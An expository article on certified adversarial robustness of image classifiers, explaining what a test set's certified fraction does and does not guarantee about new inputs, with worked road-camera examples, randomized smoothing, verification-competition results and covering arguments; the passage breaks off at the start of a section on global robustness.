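# What the certified-robust fraction of a test set guarantees about new inputs

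## Certificates, test sets and populations

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every slightly altered version of one particular input. Researchers usually run the certification procedure on a whole test set and publish the certified fraction, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that also receive a certificate. Each proof concerns a single test input, so the proofs alone do not make this fraction a guarantee about new inputs, though readers easily take it for one because it rests on proofs.

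### Classifiers and the inputs that fool them

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. A road camera's software, for example, might label each image "car", "cyclist", "pedestrian" or "empty road". Most classifiers work through scores. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), the model computes one score per label and picks the label with the highest. The margin over another label is the winning score minus that label's score, and the classifier's choice does not change as long as every margin stays above zero.

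An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong, although a person would notice no difference. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a classifier relabelled a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change about the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. To follow their explanation, suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average size m. Changing every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the score then raises it by εmn. Each change is invisible, but n can exceed a hundred thousand, so the total can be large. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same attack to work. Such attacks still work on far larger models. In *Laundering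 AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other commercial systems with techniques more than a decade old.

Whether an image has changed only "slightly" depends on how the change is measured. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, and the most common distance between two images is the largest change to any single number (the ℓ∞ distance). An ℓ∞ distance of 2/255 means that no pixel value changes by more than two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The Euclidean distance (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so one large change can count as much as many small ones. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

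The ball of radius ε around an input x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. Even a small ball contains too many inputs to test one by one. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value can go down by one step, stay the same or go up by one step, there are 3 to the power 3,072 possible images, which is more than 10^1465.

For years researchers tested their defences against the attacks they knew, and others then found attacks that got through. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that seven of nine defences from one conference relied on an effect that hid the weakness from standard attacks without removing it. Some researchers turned to proofs of robustness instead.

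### What a certifier proves

The property to prove is local robustness. In the definition of Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, a classifier F is ε-locally robust at x if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

This definition does not involve the true label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that assigns the same label to everything, so every input earns a certificate even though accuracy is very low. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a certificate on a wrong prediction proves only that the model stays wrong throughout the ball. The certified fraction therefore counts an input only when the prediction is also correct, which we can check on a test set because its inputs have labels.

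A certifier takes a classifier, an input and a radius, and either issues a certificate or declines. It is sound if it issues a certificate only when the classifier is robust at that input within that radius. It is complete if it declines only when the ball of that radius around the input contains a point that the classifier labels differently, and it produces that point. An incomplete certifier's method of proof may be too coarse to certify an input where the classifier is robust, so an input without a certificate is not necessarily vulnerable.

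Complete methods can take a long time to run. For standard networks the problem is NP-complete, and the running time can increase sharply as the network grows, so people who use these methods set a time limit. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for a leading certifier that had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The network classified 83.54% of the images correctly. The certifier issued certificates for 66.04% and ran out of time on 6.58%. The certified fraction is therefore a lower bound on the share of images for which the network is both correct and robust, which lies between 66.04% and 72.62%.

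A sound method can still produce a false certificate if the program that implements it has a bug. The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Some of its benchmarks are artificial problems whose verdicts the designers knew in advance, included to catch false proofs. Eight of the thirteen tools in 2026 had at least one result that the organisers listed as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. That list includes faulty attacks as well as false proofs, so it overstates the problem with certificates, but it is a reason to ask which program produced them. Most papers, including the one by Mangal and colleagues, assume that the certifier is sound.

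### Two ways to certify

One family of methods bounds what the network can output over the whole ball. The certifier starts from the range of values each pixel may take and works forward through the layers, computing at each one a region that is sure to contain everything the layer could produce. The exact region soon becomes hard to work with, so Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, enclose it in a slightly larger convex one, over which a computer can optimise efficiently. If the "cyclist" score at the last layer cannot fall below 2.1 anywhere in the enlarged region and no other score can rise above 1.8, no image in the ball can change the label, because the enlarged region includes every output the real network can reach. If the bounds overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may come from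 a point in the enlarged region that no actual image produces. The best tools in the 2026 competition reduce this excess by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each case separately. Brau and colleagues describe a related method that needs less computation, in which the designer builds the network with a known limit L on how fast its scores can change as the input moves. Under Euclidean distance, the certified radius is then the margin divided by √2·L.

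The other family, called randomized smoothing, adds random noise and takes a vote. Cohen and colleagues turn any classifier f into a new one, g, which labels an image by adding fresh Gaussian noise to each of many copies, running f on them all and returning the most frequent label. A small change to the image leaves the distribution of noisy copies largely overlapping with the old one, so a label that wins by a wide lead before the change cannot lose after it. The certified radius, measured in Euclidean (ℓ2) distance, grows with the strength of the noise and the size of the lead. The certificate applies to g and does not cover f on its own. Because f can be a network of any size or design, smoothing was in 2019 the only method that worked on ImageNet, a benchmark of full-size photographs, where Cohen and colleagues reached a certified fraction of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Since the program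 estimates the vote from a finite number of copies, each certificate carries a small, controllable chance of error. The sampling is also slow, and Mangal and colleagues note that researchers typically run such certifiers on only 1% of the ImageNet validation images.

### Three claims about one camera

Suppose a team has 1,000 labelled test images from a road camera, 900 taken by day and 100 by night. The team fixes a radius ε and runs a sound certifier on all of them. For 620 images, 600 taken by day and 20 by night, the classifier is correct and the certifier issues a certificate. The certified fraction is 62% overall, but two thirds for the day images and one fifth for the night images.

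The figures are invented, but the procedure is ordinary. One benchmark in the 2026 competition concerns German traffic signs and consists of 45 separate problems, each of which pairs one network with one image and one radius. Certifiers work like this generally, an image at a time, and any statement about many images is something that people assemble afterwards. From the road-camera results the team might assemble any of these:

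- "This image is safe from changes up to ε."
- "62% of these images are."
- "62% of future images will be."

They sound like one claim at growing scale. In fact they need a proof, a count and a statistical inference respectively.

The claim about a single image depends only on its certificate, regardless of whether the team picked the image at random or because it looked easy. Such a claim is a pointwise guarantee. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) explains that one counterexample inside the radius refutes a certificate, whereas individual failures, however many, do not refute a score against known attacks, because the score already allows for them.

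To get from there to "62% of these images", the team only has to add up. With C(x) = 1 when the certifier issues a certificate for x and 0 when it declines, the certified fraction of n test images x₁, …, xₙ with true labels y₁, …, yₙ is

(number of i with F(xᵢ) = yᵢ and C(xᵢ) = 1) / n = 620 / 1,000.

The certified fraction is as certain as the 620 proofs and the labels, but it applies only to the images in the test set. If the team had removed every difficult image beforehand, the resulting percentage would be just as true of the images that remained.

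The claim about future images concerns a different quantity, the population certified accuracy:

p = P( F(X) = Y and C(X) = 1 ),

where X is an image drawn at random from some population and Y is its true label. Nothing in the 620 proofs bears on image number 1,001. To get from 62% to a statement about p, the team has to name the population, say how the 1,000 images came out of it, and then allow for the luck of the draw, which standard confidence bounds can do. The result is a range for p that holds with high probability under those assumptions. It is also only a marginal guarantee, that is, one about the average over the population. Even if p were exactly 62%, a particular image from tomorrow night might have no certificate at all.

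Experiments show the difference between counting the certified inputs in a test set and predicting robustness on new ones. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares networks trained with different random seeds and finds that their certified robustness varies much more than their accuracy. Networks with above-average certified robustness on one test set did not always keep that lead on a second. This could happen even if every certificate on the first set were correct.

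People want the forecast anyway because they install cameras to process new images. The forecast is also attractive technically because, as Mangal and colleagues prove, p is a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy against every attacker who stays within ε, including those using methods not yet invented. Tests against a list of known attacks cannot provide such a bound. An image that counts towards p keeps its correct prediction under every allowed change, and its true label also stays the same, provided that no change of size ε alters what the image shows. An attacker can therefore cause errors only on the remaining images. If p were 0.62 for the road camera, the classifier would on average label at least 62% of images correctly, even if someone tampered with every one.

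Researchers tend to report counts on a test set in words that suggest forecasts about new inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues state in their abstract that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 can cause "more than 35% test error" on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their introduction says more carefully that no attack can misclassify more than 35% "of the test examples". Wong and Kolter write of a classifier that "provably has less than 5.8% test error" for the same limit on pixel changes. In machine learning, "test error" can mean the error on a particular test set or the expected error on new data, and "provably" fits only the first meaning. Wong and Kolter acknowledge this. They credit a rival method with guarantees that generalise to new data under suitable assumptions, and say that their own paper does not address generalisation.

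## How to read the certified fraction

Papers print the certified fraction under several names, among them certified accuracy, verified accuracy and certified robust accuracy, and usually as a single percentage. That percentage belongs to one classifier, one test set, one certifier, one distance and one radius, and a change to any of them can move it. Written as a function of the radius r, the certified fraction of n test inputs is

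CF(r) = (number of i with F(xᵢ) = yᵢ and R(xᵢ) ≥ r) / n,

where R(xᵢ) is the largest radius at which the certifier issues a certificate for xᵢ.

### Correct and certified

Suppose the road camera's classifier labels 880 of the 1,000 test images correctly, and the certifier issues 650 certificates at the team's radius, 30 of them for wrong predictions.

| | Certified | Not certified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
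| Correct label | 620 | 260 | 880 |
| Wrong label | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

The accuracy is 88%, the certification rate 65% and the certified fraction 62%. A high certification rate means little on its own, since a classifier that gives every image the same label reaches 100%. A reader can't work out the certified fraction from the other two numbers, because they are compatible with anything from 53% to 65%, depending on how many certificates fall on wrong predictions.

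Some evaluations exclude misclassified images from the start. The camera team would then report 620 out of 880, or 70%, the share of correct predictions that have a certificate. The proofs are the same and only the denominator has changed, so it helps to check which images a reported percentage is based on.

### Radius and distance

A certificate for a large ball also covers every smaller ball around the same input, so the certified fraction never rises as the radius grows. At radius zero it equals the accuracy. The network in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has a known limit on how fast its scores can change, and it labels 85.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its certified fraction is 73.2% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, 58.8% at 72/255 and 43.3% at 108/255. AOL, an older network in the same comparison, has certified fractions of 64.0% at the smallest of these radii and 49.0% at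 the largest, so which network looks more robust depends on the radius reported.

The meaning of a certified radius depends on the distance used to measure it. If an image has d values and the largest change to any of them is s, the Euclidean size of the whole change is between s and s·√d. A full-size ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. Changing every value by one step out of 255 therefore gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.5, well outside a certified radius of 0.5, although nobody could see the change. Changing only a tenth of the values by one step stays within that radius. An ℓ∞ certificate at 2/255 covers a two-step change to every value at once but does not cover a three-step change to even one value. Two certified fractions "at radius 0.5" are comparable only if both use the same distance and the same scale for pixel values.

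### Between proof and attack

What most readers want to know about the test set is a third quantity, the share of inputs on which the classifier is both correct and robust, whether or not anybody has proved it. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, call this the true robust accuracy and show how to enclose it:

certified fraction ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ share that survives attack.

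The certified fraction is a lower bound on the fraction of test inputs that are robust, because a sound certifier never certifies an input that is not robust. The fraction that survives an attack is an upper bound, because a successful attack finds an altered input that gets a different label, which proves that the original input is not robust. An input that survives may be robust, or the attack may have been too weak.

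If the camera team now attacks the 260 images that are correct but uncertified and breaks 140 of them, the other 120 have neither a proof of robustness nor a counterexample. The classifier is therefore correct and robust on between 620 and 740 images, or 62% to 74% of the test set. Of the 380 images outside the certified fraction, the classifier got 120 wrong without any attack, the attack broke 140, and the robustness of the other 120 is unknown, so it would be wrong to report that 38% of the images are vulnerable.

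A complete certifier with a time limit produces the same kind of interval, where the undecided images are the ones that timed out. Ladner and colleagues report such results for five networks besides the one with a certified fraction of 66.04%, all under the same 1,000-second limit. The last column of the table below adds the timeouts to the certified fraction.

| Test set and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified fraction | Timed out | Upper bound |
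|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

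In the first pair, the standard network's certified fraction is almost six points higher, but the wide network may be robust on more images because its upper bound is higher. The intervals overlap in all three pairs, so the results show only which network in each pair is easier for the certifier to handle, not which is more robust on its test images.

A better certifier can raise the lower bound on the robust fraction without any change to the network. Maleki and colleagues certified 22% of the images for a network trained on handwritten digits, using a single slow method. When they ran a fast method first and the slow one only on the remaining images, they certified 36%, and the running time fell from 156 minutes to 72. The 22% figure had therefore understated the robust fraction by at least 14 percentage points. In theory, the slow method should have certified every image the fast one could,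 but its calculation did not converge on some images. Attacks put the upper bound on the robust fraction at 48%.

Maleki and colleagues also warn that a network trained to suit one method of proof can do badly under another. Comparing two networks under a single certifier may therefore partly measure how well each suits that certifier.

The interval is valid only if the proof and the attack concern the same classifier, inputs and ball. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares the two for a system that detects malicious network traffic, and finds that robustness under attack exceeds the certified fraction in every test, by up to 30 points. But the attacks have an ℓ∞ limit numerically equal to the certificates' Euclidean radius, so the attacker can search a larger region. Robustness under attack also excludes inputs that the system already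 misclassified. The paper rightly calls the comparison a consistency check. It plausibly attributes the wide margin to conservative certificates, computed from only 200 noisy copies of each input. However, the researchers designed the attacks against a substitute model and then transferred them, so the attacks may be weak, which would also widen the margin.

### The smoothing theorem

For randomized smoothing, the certified radius comes from a formula. Let f be the original classifier, g its smoothed version and σ the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. Suppose that for noisy copies of an image, f returns label A with probability at least pA, and every other label with probability at most pB, where pA is the larger. Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns A for every altered version of the image at a Euclidean distance of less than

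R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 1.28 for p = 0.9.

The proof constructs the classifier that is worst for label A among those that match the two probabilities. That classifier separates the labels with flat boundaries at right angles to the direction of the change. If an attacker moves the image by a distance s, the probability of A can fall as low as Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − s/σ), and the probability of a rival can rise as high as Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + s/σ). R is the distance at which the two are equal. Nobody can improve the formula without knowing more about f, because the worst-case classifier changes its answer just beyond R.

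Take a road image with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, and noise of σ = 0.5. Suppose f answers "cyclist" for 90% of noisy copies and "pedestrian" for 5%, with the rest spread over other labels. Then

R = 0.25 × (1.282 + 1.645) ≈ 0.73.

At that distance "cyclist" could have dropped to 43% and "pedestrian" could have climbed to 43%. Anywhere closer, "cyclist" still wins.

A program has to estimate these probabilities from a sample. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to compute a lower confidence bound on pA. They then assume that a single other label has all the remaining probability, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(pA). If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "cyclist", the lower bound is about 0.897 and the certified radius is 0.63. With 900 out of 1,000, the lower bound is about 0.867 and the radius is 0.56. At r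 = 0.6, the same network's certified fraction therefore includes this image with 100,000 copies but not with 1,000.

The sample size also limits the radius that the program can certify. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the limit is about 3.8σ at the confidence level that Cohen and colleagues use. With σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, their certified fraction is 29% at radius 1.5 and zero at radius 2.0. It drops to zero because 2.0 is above the limit of about 1.9, not because an attack succeeded. They also construct a classifier whose smoothed version gives the same answer everywhere, so no change to an input can change its answer, yet the formula certifies only a tiny radius around one of its inputs.

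More noise raises the largest radius that can be certified but lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.12 is correct on 83% of the images and has a certified fraction of zero at radius 0.5. With σ = 1.00, it is correct on only 47%, but its certified fraction at that radius is 34%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tries to reduce this trade-off by choosing the noise level separately for each input, and proves that the certificates remain valid as long as the level is constant within each certified region.

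### Certificates that may be false

In smoothing, the program issues a false certificate on any given image with probability at most α, a parameter that Cohen and colleagues set to 0.001. They call the number they report an approximate certified accuracy because it may include a few images with false certificates.

Their Appendix D turns it into a proper lower bound. Let Y be the number of test images that the program counts as correct and certified, out of n. Then with probability at least 1 − ρ, the share of test images on which g really is correct and robust at the stated radius is at least

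(1/(1 − α)) · [ Y/n − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/n) − ln(1/ρ)/(3n) ].

An image that should not be counted has at most a probability α of being counted by mistake, so on average there are at most αn such errors. The terms with ρ allow for more errors than the average. The factor in front corrects for subtracting α as if every test image could cause an error, when only the images that should not be counted can.

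If the road-camera team had used smoothing with α = 0.001 and wanted a bound that holds with probability 99.9%, its count of 620 would give a lower bound of 61.4%. The bound would be 60.2% with α = 0.01 and 57.1% with α = 0.05. Cohen and colleagues applied the correction to 500 ImageNet images and found the difference negligible, so they print the uncorrected figures. The correction accounts for the noise that the certifier draws but not for the random choice of test images, so the corrected bound still applies only to those images.

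The bound also does not show which certificates are false. With 1,000 images and α = 0.001, one false certificate would not be surprising. Hu and colleagues argue that even a rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that a lower rate requires many more noisy copies. The objection is fair for radii close to the ceiling, but elsewhere lowering α shrinks the radius only slightly. In the cyclist example with 100,000 copies, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius from 0.632 to 0.628. With the lower α, the chance that any of 1,000 certificates is false is at most 0.1%.

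### From the proof to the program

Proofs about networks usually treat the weights and pixels as exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, starting with 100,000,000, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A network performs millions of operations, and different chips and software libraries order them differently, so the same network can produce slightly different scores on two machines.

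This caused trouble at the 2025 verification competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe counterexamples that changed the network's answer on the machine that found them but not on the organisers' machine. The organisers scored the event twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. The looser rule made more counterexamples valid, and these contradicted more of the proofs, so the number of results listed as incorrect rose from 2 to 20 for one tool and from 0 to 19 for another.

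Neither rule is obviously right. Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance changes the problem, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another correctly refutes the relaxed one. In 2026 the organisers fixed the software version and required the altered input to lie exactly within the permitted region. A counterexample whose output fell short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001 still earned points, but could not overturn another tool's proof. The organisers concede that verdicts very close to a boundary may still depend on numerical details.

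Floating-point errors threaten the certified fraction only through inputs that the certifier passes by a tiny margin. If the lowest possible "cyclist" score is 0.3 above the other scores, an error in the sixth decimal place is harmless, but a lead of 0.0000001 proves little about the real device. Some tools address this by rounding every bound in the cautious direction. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors according to its developers, who do not claim the same for graphics processors.

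A smoothing certificate covers the ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies of an input, but the installed program takes a finite vote and abstains when the result is close. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change the ideal winner, but may bring the vote close enough to a tie that the program abstains.

### Figures old and new

The certified fraction of 49% that Cohen and colleagues reached on ImageNet in 2019 is still the best-known result in the field. They measured it on 500 test images because certifying each one took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 validation images this way would take more than 1,500 hours of graphics-processor time. Researchers have since improved smoothing by removing some of the noise before classification, so the 2019 figures are no longer the method's limit.

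Hu and colleagues give recent ImageNet figures for their LipNeXt networks, whose certificates involve no sampling and have no α.

| ImageNet, Euclidean distance | Radius | Accuracy | Certified fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The gap between the headline numbers, 49% for smoothing and 41.2% for LipNeXt, understates the difference between the two methods, because the smoothing result is for a radius more than three times as large. At radius 1.0, where they can be compared directly, LipNeXt is well behind the older smoothing result, but it clearly improves on earlier networks of its own kind, the best of which had reached 14.2% at that radius. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with artificial images added to the training data, LipNeXt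 reaches 92.7% accuracy and a certified fraction of 81.7% at a radius of 0.14.

Some new figures warrant more caution because they are based on approximations. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81.0% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0 (the sum of all pixel changes), compared with 29.2% for an earlier method that used the same type of noise. To save time, the new method calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network near each input, so the resulting percentage is a certified fraction only if a proof also bounds the approximation's error.

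A competition score counts the problems a tool solved, whether by proof or by counterexample, so it is not a certified fraction. In the 2026 main track, the winning tool solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The problems also range from aircraft collision warnings to power grids, and their designers chose many of them for difficulty. For one image benchmark, they removed every picture that a simple method could certify or a standard attack could break. The previous year's winner solved 2,575 problems, but from a smaller set of benchmarks, so the increase does not measure progress.

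### What 62% does not mean

The certified fraction describes the test set as a whole, but people sometimes misread it as the probability that a particular image is safe, even when the radius, distance and certifier are all stated. The road camera's certified fraction of 62% is the share of test images that have a certificate, and a reader can look up whether a given test image is one of them. For a picture outside the test set, the 62% figure doesn't account for anything else the reader knows about it. If the picture shows a road at night, the more relevant figure is the certified fraction of the night images in the test set, which is 20%.

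The 62% is a share of the test images, though some readers take it for the share of all possible images on which the classifier is stable. The calculation does not measure volume, and the certified balls around 620 images fill almost none of the space of possible images.

The 620 proofs show that if someone altered all 1,000 test images, each by the worst change within the radius, the classifier would still label at least 620 of them correctly. This does not mean that an attack on the camera would succeed 38% of the time, because the outcome depends on the image and on what the attacker knows. An attacker who can choose which image to alter would start with one of the other 380, and would always succeed on an image for which they already have a counterexample. On a correct and certified image, an attack within the radius always fails, however often the attacker tries.

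## Why certified regions around test inputs do not cover new ones

Each certificate covers every image in a ball around one test image, so the road camera's 620 certificates cover far more than 620 images. A larger test set could cover more, but the certified balls would still not include every image the camera could ever take. The team therefore cannot rely on proofs alone and still needs sampling.

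### How many balls it would take

Under the ℓ∞ distance, a ball is a box, because each input value can move up or down by the radius independently of the others. If the values run from 0 to 1 and the radius is 8/255, each box is 16/255 wide, and covering the range of one value takes 16 boxes side by side. Covering every combination of two values takes 16 × 16 boxes, and covering every combination of d values takes 16^d.

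| Input | Number of values | Boxes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft on a possible collision course | 5 | about 1 million |
| Handwritten digit, 28 by 28 pixels | 784 | about 10^944 |
| Colour image, 32 by 32 pixels | 3,072 | about 10^3,699 |
| Full-size ImageNet picture | 150,528 | about 10^181,253 |

Arranging the boxes more efficiently barely reduces the number needed. One box fills a fraction (16/255)^d of the space, so for an image with 3,072 values, even a perfect arrangement needs at least 10^3,693 boxes. A computer can work through a million boxes, but increasing the test set from a thousand images to a billion would make no noticeable difference to how much of the space is covered.

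### How far apart real images are

Most of those boxes contain only images that look like television static, which a road camera never produces. Covering the images that do occur might take far fewer boxes. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) supports this objection by estimating that images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet vary in far fewer independent directions than they have pixels.

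*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) puts the intrinsic dimension of images of the handwritten digit 1 between 8 and 11, although the eight methods it compares give estimates from 8 to 85. If the low range is right and each direction spans 0 to 1, five boxes cover one direction at a radius of 0.1, which is common for MNIST. Covering all images of the digit would then take between 5^8 and 5^11 boxes, or roughly 400,000 to 49 million. The survey had 6,742 images of the digit. These counts are only a rough guide, since the real images lie on a curved surface of unknown extent, but they are no longer absurdly large. Whether certified balls reach new images then depends on how far apart real images are.

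In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each test image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest of these distances for each dataset.

| Images | Usual radius | Smallest distance between different labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.220 |
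| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 |

A ball of the usual radius around a training image therefore never contains a test image with a different label. But the covering argument works only if new images fall into balls around old images with the same label, and these figures don't rule that out. For example, a new picture of a cyclist could still be very close to an old one.

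Distances between images, measured without regard to their labels, suggest that a new input is unlikely to fall inside a certified region around a test input. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) compared every MNIST test image with the image closest to it. The closest pair was 0.33 apart and most pairs were much further apart, so a ball of radius 0.1 around one test image contains no other. For CIFAR-10, *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) reports the average squared difference per pixel value between a held-out image and its nearest training image, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 46 of the 255 brightness steps. A radius of 8/255 allows no value to change by more than eight steps.

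Some test images could be much closer to a training image than the average, but another experiment limits how many. In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave each CIFAR-10 test image the label of its nearest training image, by ℓ∞ distance, and were wrong 82% of the time. (They label this figure accuracy in a column heading but treat it as an error rate in the text, and 82% accuracy would be implausibly high for so crude a method.) For those 82%, the nearest training image has a different label, so Yang and colleagues' measurement implies that no training image is closer than 0.220. At most 18% of the test images can therefore lie within 8/255 (about 0.031) of a training image.

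The same result shows why larger balls would not help. If all the balls around training images grew at the same rate, most test images would first fall into a ball with the wrong label.

Some test images do closely resemble other images. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found near-duplicates in the training set for 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of those in CIFAR-100, a version with 100 labels. A road camera that photographs the same empty junction every second would produce many more near-duplicates. Even between those photographs, a slight change in the light can shift thousands of pixel values by more than eight steps.

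Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) tested the covering argument on MNIST in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*. The neighbourhoods of the training images covered 0% of the test images. In one of their examples, the network classifies an altered training image of a 1 as an 8, although it is only 0.2 away from the original. The certified ball around the original must therefore have a radius below 0.2, and the test image whose nearest neighbour is that original lies much further away.

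Geng and colleagues then tried regions of a different shape. Each unit in their network is either active or inactive for a given input, and images of the same digit tend to share much of this pattern. For a given digit, they recorded which units were consistently active or inactive across nearly all training images, and used a certifier to prove that every input with that pattern gets that digit's label. Such a region contained up to 84% of the test images. This is a large improvement, but the 84% is again a share of a test set, and the proof does not establish how many future images will have the pattern.

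Yang and colleagues prove that if images with different labels are always at least 2r apart in the whole population, then some classifier is correct and robust at radius r on every image in it, including new ones. But that classifier compares an input with every possible image of each label, and a finite sample does not contain them all. They also note that they measured distances only in particular collections of images, and that the population may contain closer pairs too rare to appear in them.

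Some datasets contain closer pairs. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports that, among 10,000 German traffic-sign images, the closest two with different labels are 0.07 apart in ℓ∞ distance, or about 18 brightness steps. The balls around those two images overlap at any radius above 0.035, so no sound certifier can certify the correct label for both.

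### Proofs that need no test set

A certifier can also work on regions that are not balls around known inputs. In the general form of the problem, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) sets it out, someone specifies a region 𝒳 and a property ψ, and the certifier tries to prove that

ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in 𝒳.

In local robustness, 𝒳 is a ball around one input, and ψ requires every point in the ball to get the label at its centre. With a different 𝒳, one proof can cover a whole class of situations.

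The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Its developers replaced a lookup table of more than two gigabytes with 45 small networks. Each takes five numbers: the other aircraft's distance, angle and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. An earlier certification effort had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out errors at inputs between the simulated ones.

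*Reluplex* (2017) presents a complete certifier and applies it to these networks. Engineers express a property, such as "if the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never reports clear of conflict", as ranges for the five inputs and a condition on the output. The certifier searches the whole region for an input that violates the property. Each of the 300 units in a network outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input on unchanged. Once the certifier fixes one of these two cases for every unit, the network becomes a linear function, which is easy to search. Trying every combination of cases would take 2^300 searches, but after the certifier had fixed the cases for about 10% of the units, the bounds it had already computed often determined the rest.

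The researchers proved two properties about aircraft directly ahead for all 42 networks they checked. They proved a third, about a distant and much slower aircraft, for 41 networks and ran out of time on four, after a total of about 110 hours. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice for a distant, slow aircraft, and 35 networks violated it. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice. The usefulness of a proof over a region is therefore limited by the property chosen for it.

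These proofs can cover encounters that nobody has simulated, without sampling, because five physical quantities describe the relevant situations. But nobody knows how to write "every picture that shows a cyclist" as ranges of pixel values, and Geng and colleagues observe that doing so would be no easier than programming the classifier by hand. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen similarly note that the relevant certified balls have no formal description, so researchers use the balls around test images as a stand-in, with no guarantee for the others.

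### Robustness everywhere at once

Another way to avoid describing the relevant images is to demand robustness at every possible input. This is global robustness, and its most direct definition is

F(x) = F(y) for all inputs x and y with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε.

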